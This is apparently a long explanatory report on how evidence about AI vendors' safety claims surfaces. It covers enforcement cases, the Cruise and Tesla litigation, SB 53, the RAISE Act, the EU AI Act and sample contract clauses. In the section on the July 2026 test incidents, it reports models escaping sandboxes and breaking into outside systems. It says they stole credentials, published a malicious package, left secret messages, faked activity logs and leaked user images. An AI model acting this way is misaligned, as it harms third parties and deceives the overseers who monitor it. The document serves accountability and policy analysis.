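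The rule covers only objective claims. "Detects all guns" is objective because evidence could support or refute it, but "AI you can trust" is probably too vague. Brinsa points out that words such as "sandboxed" and "monitored" could be either objective or too vague. If a salesperson tells a business that the vendor's agents run in contained environments, the vendor may well have to support that claim.

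### Four cases about accuracy

The FTC used Section 5 against three companies that sold AI products, and Texas used its own powers against a fourth. All four settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

| Company and product | Claim | What the agency alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces Technologies, summaries of hospital records | Fewer than one "severe hallucination" per 100,000 | The figure was "likely inaccurate" | Settled with Texas in 2024; Pieces denies wrongdoing |
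| Evolv, weapons scanners | Detects all weapons and ignores harmless items | Scanners missed weapons; false alarms reached 50% at a higher setting | Settled with the FTC in 2024; Evolv neither admits nor denies the allegations |
| IntelliVision, face recognition | No gender or racial bias; trained on millions of faces | No adequate evidence of zero bias; training images of about 100,000 people | Settled with the FTC; final order in force |
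| Workado, AI text detector | 98% accuracy | About 53% on non-academic text | Settled with the FTC; final order in force |

Texas investigators saw far more of Pieces' evidence than its hospital customers could. A company spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the investigation included an interview and extensive documents showing how Pieces classified errors and calculated its figures. Pieces had an AI system check a random sample of summaries and flag any that might contain a severe error, and a doctor then reviewed the flagged ones.

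This saves doctors' time, but they would never see a severe error the checking system missed. If the system caught only half the severe errors, the true rate would be twice the measured one. Pieces also advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001%, or one in 100,000. The company said there was no industry standard for classifying such errors, so a hospital could not tell from the names alone how "critical" and "severe" differed. Under the settlement, Pieces must disclose how it defines and calculates any accuracy figure it uses in marketing.

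The state's announcement claimed more than its evidence supported. In *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement…* (2024), the Texas Attorney General's office wrote that Pieces had made deceptive claims, but also that the company's error rates were "likely inaccurate" and "may have deceived hospitals". Pieces replied that the announcement misrepresented the agreement, which it said did not mention the safety of its products. The announcement gave hospitals no corrected error rate.

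#### Evolv's "independent" test

Evolv sold its scanners to schools as a faster and more accurate alternative to metal detectors. The FTC alleged that they failed to detect a seven-inch knife that someone brought into a school in October 2022 and used to stab a student. Officials then raised the scanners' sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. Evolv's claims that the scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless items might each have been roughly true at some setting, but schools needed both to be true at the same setting.

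The FTC also objected to how Evolv described an outside test. Evolv had advertised a report by the University of Southern Mississippi's National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security as validation by a "fully independent third party". The FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the experiment, worked with the center to remove negative information from the report, and sponsored lunches at the center's conferences (Ferguson, 2024, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). According to the complaint, Evolv disclosed none of this.

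NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* describes a 25-page public version of the report, in which the scanner performed relatively well, and a withheld 52-page version. In the longer version, the scanner detected most guns but missed two very small handguns, and it detected only 58% of knives. The security research firm IPVM got the longer version in 2022 because someone released it by mistake in response to a public records request. The university refused to give NBC a copy.

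A school would have had good reason to trust the public report, since a named outside body had tested the product at a real stadium. Even a careful reading of this shorter report would not have revealed what Evolv allegedly helped remove. This is a reason to ask any vendor that advertises third-party testing who designed the test and who could edit the report.

Evolv disagreed with the allegations and told NBC that the FTC "did not challenge the core efficacy" of its products. This is hard to reconcile with the complaint, which alleged that the scanners did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings. But Evolv is right that the settlement contains no finding about how well the scanners work.

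The court entered the order on December 5, 2024. Under the terms in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), Evolv may make claims about weapons detection if it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them, although news reports described the order as a ban on such claims. The evidence must come from tests that qualified people carried out and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. The FTC may pose as a customer to check whether Evolv is complying.

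The order did not require Evolv to pay anything. It gave some schools 60 days to cancel their contracts, but excluded schools that had tried the scanners for at least 30 days before buying or had bought 15 or more. Ferguson explains that in 2021 the Supreme Court stopped the FTC from using this part of its law to recover money for past violations. He thought even the right to cancel was at "the very edge" of what the FTC could require.

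Under these limits, a company's first misleading claim may cost it little in court, although Evolv also faced an investor lawsuit and a Securities and Exchange Commission investigation. A company that breaks a final FTC order risks much more, since the maximum civil penalty was $53,088 per violation when the FTC announced Workado's settlement.

#### IntelliVision and Workado

The two main allegations against IntelliVision required different evidence. Outsiders could test the face recognition software for bias. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that results from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government laboratory that tests such software, undermined the company's claims. But product tests could not have shown how many people were in the training images. The FTC alleged that IntelliVision had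 used images of about 100,000 people and created variants of them with software, rather than training on millions of faces.

The FTC alleged that IntelliVision lacked evidence for its claim of "zero" bias, so the agency did not have to prove that the software was biased. The claim would have been extremely difficult to support because any measurable difference between groups would contradict it. The FTC's final order bars IntelliVision from claiming that its software is unbiased unless it relies on competent and reliable testing.

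The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) alleges that developers had trained or tuned the model behind Workado's detector to classify academic writing, while Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing content. The accuracy figure may have been reasonable for some other use, but a high score on academic essays would not have supported a claim about marketing content. Chatbot vendors could make the same mistake by testing refusals in English and advertising the result to customers who write in Spanish.

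In the FTC's announcement, an official said that the detector "did no better than a coin toss", which may be too harsh. According to the FTC's legal notice, 53% is the share of non-academic AI-generated text that the detector classified correctly. The notice doesn't include how often the detector wrongly flagged human writing. A detector that caught 53% of AI text and never flagged human text would be much better than a coin toss, though still far below 98%.

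The FTC approved the final order 3–0 after public comment. The proposed order required Workado to describe its supporting evidence on its website within a day of making a new claim. This would help customers more than a general promise to be truthful, because they could compare the evidence with how they planned to use the product before buying it.

### Cruise's crash report

Vendors also make statements to regulators, who may depend on those statements to know what happened. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

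According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise employees held a video call with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, the morning after the crash. They described the crash but not the dragging. They tried to show a video, but technical problems kept the part that showed the dragging from playing.

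That afternoon, Cruise submitted a written report that again left out the dragging, although NHTSA had specifically asked on the form for details from before, during and after the crash. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day. Ten days after the crash, it submitted another report and still did not correct the omission.

NHTSA could have learned about the dragging by watching the video, so the case is less simple than a cover-up in which a company destroys the evidence. But officials and researchers often use written reports to count and compare crashes, and anyone relying on the written report here would have missed the most alarming part of the car's behavior. The car had failed to notice a person trapped beneath it, which is a different problem from failing to avoid someone who suddenly appears in the road.

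Cruise admitted the criminal charge of providing a false record to influence a federal investigation, which is much stronger evidence than a settlement without admission. Prosecutors agreed to defer prosecution for three years if Cruise paid $500,000, ran a safety compliance program and reported on it annually. They gave Cruise credit for sharing privileged documents, making witnesses available and publishing the findings of its own investigation. Cruise had also parted with the employees it held responsible.

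Cruise had already suffered larger consequences. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* reports that NHTSA had fined it $1.5 million and that California had revoked its permit. General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Cruise's three-year agreement with prosecutors dates from November 2024, so it should last until late 2027. Prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms before then.

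### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In a case against Tesla, the missing evidence was inside the customer's car. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to pay attention. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside it.

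After a serious crash, a Tesla can send the company a "snapshot" of its recordings. Electrek (2025) used the trial transcript to reconstruct what happened to the snapshot from McGee's car. Within about three minutes of the crash, the car packed its video, sensor readings and other data into a single file, sent it to Tesla's server and deleted its own copy. Police and the plaintiffs' lawyers spent years trying to get the data, which Tesla said it could not find.

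In April 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) described how Tesla said it normally stores these files. Tesla's system first indexes a file by the identification number of the car's Autopilot computer, then indexes the processed data by a trip number. Tesla could therefore search for a particular crash in two ways, so a snapshot stored normally should have been easy to find, though a deletion or an indexing error could have made it harder.

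The plaintiffs hired Alan Moore, an engineer who reconstructs accidents, to recover data from the Autopilot computer. They also got help from a hacker known as greentheonly, who had posted data from damaged Teslas online. According to the Washington Post account quoted in FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling*, greentheonly opened a copy of the computer's contents and within minutes found important data that the car had marked for deletion but not yet erased. He also found confirmation that Tesla had received the car's snapshot moments after the crash.

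The recovered files contradicted Tesla's position that the data were unavailable. They are strong evidence that Tesla received the snapshot. Electrek calls the company's conduct "deception and misdirection", but the files can't show whether employees later hid the data or carelessly failed to find them. Investigators would need internal messages or testimony to determine that.

This kind of recovery would be much harder with a chatbot. The plaintiffs could examine the car's computer because it had survived the crash and they could get a copy of its contents. The complete record of a ChatGPT conversation, including any classifier's decision to allow a reply, is on OpenAI's servers. If OpenAI said it could not find the classifier's record, the user would have no other copy to examine.

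Tesla blamed McGee for the crash. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that this defense had worked in an earlier trial over a fatal crash in which the driver had been drinking. But the people McGee hit had not chosen to use Autopilot, and the judge ruled that a jury should hear the main claims that the system was defective.

In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the jury awarded $42.6 million to compensate Angulo and Benavides' estate, plus $200 million to punish Tesla. The verdict concerns one crash and does not establish how often Autopilot fails or whether Tesla's published safety statistics are accurate.

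Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to throw out the verdict, but she refused in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supported" it. The case is now pending before the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). The Chamber, a business group, has asked the court to overturn the verdict.

Florida, Alabama and Georgia have made a similar request, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. They want the court to rule for Tesla or order a new trial. If the court upholds the finding of liability, they want it to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, which on the jury's figures would reduce them from $200 million to about $128 million. The appeal could change the verdict or the damages, but not the fact that the data was recovered.

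### The FTC's investigation of AI developers

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. The investigation had begun that summer, and officials told CBS News that it started before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), also from CBS News, reports that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October. The agency reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

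Axios then reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. The FTC has not announced a finding against either company.

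The agency could bring a case for deception or unfairness. For deception, it would have to show that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important. For unfairness, it would have to show an actual or likely substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by benefits. Brinsa notes that general anxiety about advanced AI would not meet the unfairness test, because speculative harm does not count.

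The FTC could fill one of the gaps in voluntary audits by METR and others, because it can subpoena records of every relevant test, including any that a company did not mention to its auditors. It can also demand earlier drafts of the system card and messages about which results to publish. It could then compare the date employees learned of a failure with the date of the next reassuring statement to customers.

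According to Brinsa, the FTC also plans to ask METR for information for the investigation. This could help the agency, since METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in and published a report about it. The request could also make companies more cautious about what they share with evaluators. Keeping fewer records would not necessarily protect them. A company without test results has no reasonable basis for an objective safety claim, and the FTC has long regarded a seller's failure to produce critical information as a possible sign of unfairness.

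### Eight states against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. Each state filed in its own courts (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*). The states allege that ChatGPT hurt young users and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety. They also allege that OpenAI created a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers a community's health or safety.

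Eight states suing OpenAI say that it designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and imitate compassion, which led users to trust it. They allege that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some people to harm themselves or others. Arizona also alleges that the chatbot sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents or the authorities what they have told it (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

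OpenAI answered that ChatGPT has protections for children, including some that many other AI products lack, and that it will keep improving them. It says its safeguards for teenagers are "designed to reduce" exposure to self-harm, violence, eating disorders and sexual content. It also says almost nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day.

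The usage figures don't rebut the most serious allegations, because a teenager in crisis who talked to ChatGPT for hours would barely affect an average across millions of users. OpenAI's point about its safeguards is more relevant, because a company that promises to reduce exposure has not promised to prevent it. In Common Sense Media's tests, ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals it should have made, which suggests that the protections are weaker than experts want. But to prove deception, the states have to show that a specific public statement by OpenAI was misleading.

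The states' claims are still unproven. If the cases go forward, the states can demand internal records that Common Sense Media did not have. OpenAI may know how many alerts its system should have sent to parents, how many it sent, and how long they took. These records could support the states' claims or OpenAI's defense.

The states want penalties, damages, changes to ChatGPT, and court restrictions on OpenAI's development of models that can improve themselves. The last request has little to do with the accuracy of OpenAI's statements about teenagers, but the complaints also cover the company's wider conduct, including the break-in at Hugging Face. Such suits can change products without a final verdict. In August, Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram in an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial and resolved claims from nearly every state.

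### The July 2026 test incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic themselves disclosed the most revealing AI incidents of 2026. On July 21, OpenAI said that models it was testing had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape their sandbox and break into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own transcripts. It found that three Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations during tests it ran with an outside partner. The test prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the machines and left them online. The first incidents were in April, and Anthropic found them in late July.

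In Brinsa's retelling of Anthropic's account, one model took login credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Another published a malicious package in the public library where Python programmers download software. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic reached two of the affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

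Neither company was running the product that customers receive. Anthropic says its standard safeguards would have blocked what happened, which is plausible because the tests removed or reduced them. But this is another safety claim, and the incidents don't confirm it. An evaluator could check it by rerunning the same tasks in a properly isolated copy of the environment with the production safeguards on. In July, Anthropic said it was discussing a review with METR that would include access to all the transcripts.

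The incidents are better evidence about the companies' controls over their own tests. Anthropic's prompt contained a definite but false statement about the system, and for about three months nobody at Anthropic compared it with the network settings or noticed the traffic. A customer who reads that a vendor tests dangerous models in isolation cannot make that comparison. OpenAI first treated the Hugging Face incident mainly as a security breach, and only later concluded that it was part of a wider pattern of models using misaligned methods to finish difficult tasks.

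On September 25, OpenAI said that its agents had sent data from internal training and testing to outside websites, including 53 images that ChatGPT users had uploaded. The users had not opted out of letting OpenAI train on their content, but few would have expected their images to end up on public image-hosting sites. The links were unlisted, but some still worked when Axios reported the story.

Axios also reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of cases in which models had bypassed restrictions or tried to. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests the companies ran. If they ran a million, a 2% rate of misbehavior would produce 20,000 cases. Many of the attempts failed, and some came from tests in which people were trying to provoke them. Still, the number does show that the companies have a lot of evidence about their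 models' behavior that the public has not seen.

### What stays out of the public record

Legal evidence usually arrives after customers need it. The FTC acted against Evolv two years after the school stabbing. The schools that could cancel their contracts had signed them 17 to 32 months before the court entered its order. The *Benavides* verdict came more than six years after the crash, and Tesla had changed Autopilot many times since. A buyer can learn from these cases how a company treated its evidence, but not how its current product performs.

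The cases are also a poor sample of the industry. For a case to exist, someone has to suffer an injury or suspect a false claim, and then persuade a lawyer or an agency to spend years on it. Workado and IntelliVision were small companies that advertised specific numbers. A larger company with vaguer claims may never face such a case, so the absence of one doesn't show that its products are safe. Incident reports have a similar bias, because a company that looks for problems will find more than one that doesn't.

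Even a successful case may reveal little, because investigators usually keep the documents they collect confidential, and a company that settles early doesn't have to present its evidence in open court. Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement before the *Benavides* trial, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). If it had accepted, the public might never have learned how the plaintiffs recovered the data.

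Tesla settled a similar case in September 2026. A Model S on Autopilot had hit a parked fire truck in California in 2023, killing the driver, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, and seriously injuring his brother. The case was more directly about Tesla's public claims than *Benavides* was, because the family alleged that the name "Autopilot" and Elon Musk's statements had misled customers about what the system could do. *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the judge considered the name misleading and let the misrepresentation claim proceed in 2025, but dismissed a claim that Tesla had concealed information. The ruling did not decide whether Tesla had committed fraud. The settlement is confidential, and no jury will hear the evidence.

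## What disclosure laws and purchase contracts can require

Investigators usually obtain a company's records after someone has been hurt or misled. Disclosure laws make companies publish or report some information earlier, and a purchase contract can give a customer rights that no law provides. The new American laws cover only catastrophic risks from the most powerful models, so a school or hospital must rely on its contract for most of the claims it cares about.

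### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

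A large developer must also publish a report with each new or substantially modified model. The report summarizes the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as this report. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. The developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so a dispute like the one over Google's Deep Think update could depend on criteria that Google wrote.

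To count as "catastrophic," a risk must be that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also have given expert help with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaped control. The definition doesn't cover a vendor's claim that its chatbot protects teenagers or a claim about an agent's permission prompts.

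SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks, which is the duty at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. But a statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless statement could still break the law.

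For example, Anthropic's report on its Claude Opus 4.6 survey did not mention that one employee's answer was missing. This looks like an honest mistake, but a court could still ask whether it was reasonable not to check 16 answers. Anthropic could reply that one missing answer was too small an error to be material.

Only the Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the large-developer category and 0.002% for a company with revenue of $50 billion.

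Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, so only state officials can compare them with a company's public statements.

Legislators removed several stronger provisions from SB 53 before passing it. These included independent audits from 2030, a maximum penalty of $10 million and public disclosure of the internal-use assessments, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without outside verification, the state may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The committee's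 chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, seemed to share this worry in August 2026, saying it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### Why the July 2026 incidents did not count

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. At an August 10 hearing, an official from that office said the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. The incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed afterward did not trigger the law either.

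Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm: unauthorized access to model weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. Nobody reported a death or injury from the break-in. The Assembly committee noted that late amendments had narrowed some of these categories to cases where harm occurred.

The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. It is the closest match, because OpenAI's agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The category excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, but someone could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception. The deception must also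 demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which is a matter of judgment. The state's conclusion is therefore defensible, but the wording did not require it.

Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the break-in. Even if OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in, the company still had to follow its own safety framework, and Bonta could examine whether it did.

On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose such attacks. Eighteen days later, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Nathan Calvin of Encode welcomed the request for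 rules on unreleased models but called OpenAI's account of its past support for SB 53 "a little funny".

OpenAI would define a serious incident as conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition would cover the Hugging Face break-in and probably the case in which a Claude model got into a database of real data. It probably would not cover OpenAI's agents posting ChatGPT users' images to public hosting sites, because the agents did not need to break into those sites. A duty to report any unauthorized release of customer data would cover that case.

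OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) still listed better reporting of serious incidents among California's needs. The paper supports the law's general approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and the government checks their claims, but it calls for the state to strengthen the organizations that check them. One co-author has since joined Anthropic, and another now works at the Office of Emergency Services.

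### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with the same size thresholds as SB 53 and similar requirements for frameworks and model reports. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the main differences. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe it has. The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can write further reporting rules.

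The New York Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Customers cannot sue under the act. Its definition of a critical safety incident closely follows California's, so a faster deadline would not have helped much with the July break-in.

New York's legislature passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois then became the first state to require audits when its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that developers above the $500 million threshold must hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance.

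The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version of the bill, set out rules for the audits, which would start in 2028. The auditor would see all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of published documents. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would report any material deviations from the requirements and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days, the company would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

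An Illinois audit could settle whether OpenAI, for example, followed its own framework when it released a model. But companies write those frameworks, so vague commitments would make an audit easier to pass. The earlier version also allowed companies to redact the copies they sent to the state.

### The EU AI Act

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose AI models, get access to the models for evaluation, and order corrective measures, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, 3% would be $1.5 billion. The same maximum applies if a provider gives the office incorrect or misleading information.

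Under the EU AI Act, providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Those with the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control (Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026)). The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, gives providers a way to show that they comply. Under its safety chapter, signatories send the AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models and use independent outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when a company looks for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. More than 180 organizations have signed a separate code on labeling AI-generated content.

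| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public information | Safety framework; report for each new or substantially modified model | Much the same as California | Summary of training content |
| Information for officials | Critical safety incidents; summaries of internal-use risk | The same, plus a statement of ownership | Technical documents on request; model reports under the Code |
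| Who can check | Attorney General | Attorney General and a new state office | AI Office, with access to the model |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts January 1, 2027 | AI Office can enforce since August 2026 |

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

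Outsiders can also report problems to the office. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes a complaint form for the public, a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers, and a procedure for companies that build products on someone else's model. That procedure could help a medical software company whose model supplier withheld technical documents.

The AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's transparency rules and bans on harmful practices when the same company provides both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* explains that national authorities generally cover other products. Many countries were late in setting up their part of the system, and only eight had told the Commission who their official contact point was by March 2026. The act's rules for high-risk systems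 do not apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

### The White House accord and the Paris Call

Companies have also made voluntary promises about outside testing. In the White House accord of September 2026, they pledged to work with outside evaluators, but the pledge left Anthropic and METR to decide between themselves what METR could see and publish.

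Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the call commits signatories to outside testing "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines. A company that skipped outside testing could say it had not been appropriate, so it would be hard to prove that the company had broken its commitment.

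A more specific promise could have legal force even if the vendor made it voluntarily. If a vendor told customers that an outside firm tested every model before release, the FTC could treat that as an objective claim and ask for the test records.

### Seth and Sankarapu's inventory

Even a well-enforced rule may require evidence that nobody outside the company can check. Seth and Sankarapu checked 21 governance instruments for this problem, including laws, voluntary standards and national guidelines. They judged what access someone would need to verify the evidence each instrument accepts. Their scale starts with observing a model's behavior, then moves to reading documents, partial access to the model's internals, full access, and finally inspection by a state.

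They compared this with the access that evaluators such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. An instrument got a green rating if that access was enough, amber if a special arrangement could provide the missing access, and red if evaluators did not have the necessary access at scale. Sixteen instruments were amber and three were red. Singapore's AI Verify was part green and part amber, and a UN resolution got no rating.

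The red ratings went to SB 53, its vetoed predecessor SB 1047, and the EU AI Act's provisions on high-risk systems. Seth and Sankarapu refer to four red instruments in their text, apparently because they counted SB 1047 twice. They also wrongly state that SB 53 has no civil penalties.

The rating for SB 53 depends heavily on interpretation. Seth and Sankarapu coded it as presuming access to behavior and documents, the same coding they gave Canada's voluntary code and the EU's rules for the most advanced models. They rated those two amber but SB 53 red, because they read it as implicitly requiring developers to establish that a model has no hidden objectives. But the law requires developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risks and to summarize the results. A developer could comply by reporting that it could not rule out hidden objectives.

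Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that their coding is partly normative, because it includes a judgment about what access a verifier should be expected to have. They checked only four of the 21 instruments against the primary text. Their main finding held when they tried different ratings for five disputed instruments. But they kept the assumption that behavioral tests cannot rule out hidden objectives, and the finding mostly follows from that assumption.

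The baseline also predates the AI Office's power to demand access to models and METR's place inside Anthropic, although Seth and Sankarapu's method would exclude METR's arrangement as a one-off. The individual ratings are therefore weak evidence about any particular law. Seth and Sankarapu recommend that laws separate claims ordinary tests can support from claims they cannot, and this advice is useful even if the ratings are wrong.

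For claims that are harder to check, one proposal is a voluntary pilot in which an outside verifier works inside a secure enclave to reproduce evidence about a model's internal workings. An independent body would set the minimum standard in advance, and the verifier would publish the outcome even if it could not reproduce the evidence. The proposal describes parts of this as feasible now for models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, but not yet for the largest models.

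### What buyers can ask for

A contract can cover claims unrelated to catastrophic risk, and a customer can enforce it without waiting for an attorney general to act. But in many standard contracts, the written agreement replaces all earlier statements, so the customer may have no contractual right to rely on a safety claim that appears only on a marketing page. The first step is therefore to copy the claim into the contract.

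Buyers can start from templates that public bodies have published, but they have to adapt them to the product and the claim. The US Office of Management and Budget's 2025 memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, tells federal agencies to write regular monitoring into their contracts and to seek notice before a vendor adds new AI features. A group of public buyers supported by the European Commission has published model clauses for AI that include a right to audit the supplier.

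Suppose a hospital wants to buy an agent that handles patient records, messages and orders, and the vendor says that it asks permission before risky actions. The hospital could propose these clauses, with its lawyers adapting them to local law:

| Subject | Clause |
|---|---|
| Risky actions | "Listed actions" are sending patient data outside the hospital, creating or changing a medication order, deleting a record, making a payment, and changing a user's access. |
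| Permission | Before each listed action, the product shall show an authorized employee the exact action and wait for approval. Silence counts as refusal. Each approval covers one action. |
| Enforcement | Software outside the model shall block any listed action without a recorded approval. An instruction to the model does not satisfy this clause. |
| Fixed version | Schedule A identifies the model, software version, system prompt, settings and remote switches that affect permission. The vendor shall keep them unchanged for 12 months, except as the next clause allows. |
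| Changes | The vendor shall give 30 days' notice of any change to Schedule A. It may make an urgent security fix immediately if it notifies the hospital within 24 hours. It shall not replace human approval with an automated check without the hospital's written consent. |
| Stated rate | The vendor warrants that fewer than 1% of attempted listed actions go ahead without approval. Before signing, it shall supply the test cases, dates, product versions, results and grading rules behind this figure. |
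| Testing | The hospital and its chosen testers may try to bypass the permission system, using fictional patient data. They may publish the results after giving the vendor 30 days to respond. The vendor shall not suspend or restrict accounts because of these tests. |
| Records and audit | The vendor shall keep logs of all listed actions, approvals and blocks for two years and provide them on request. An independent auditor chosen by the hospital may inspect the logs, settings and change history once a year and after any incident. |
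| Incidents | The vendor shall notify the hospital within 24 hours of learning that a listed action went ahead without approval, whether at this hospital or at another customer using the same version. |
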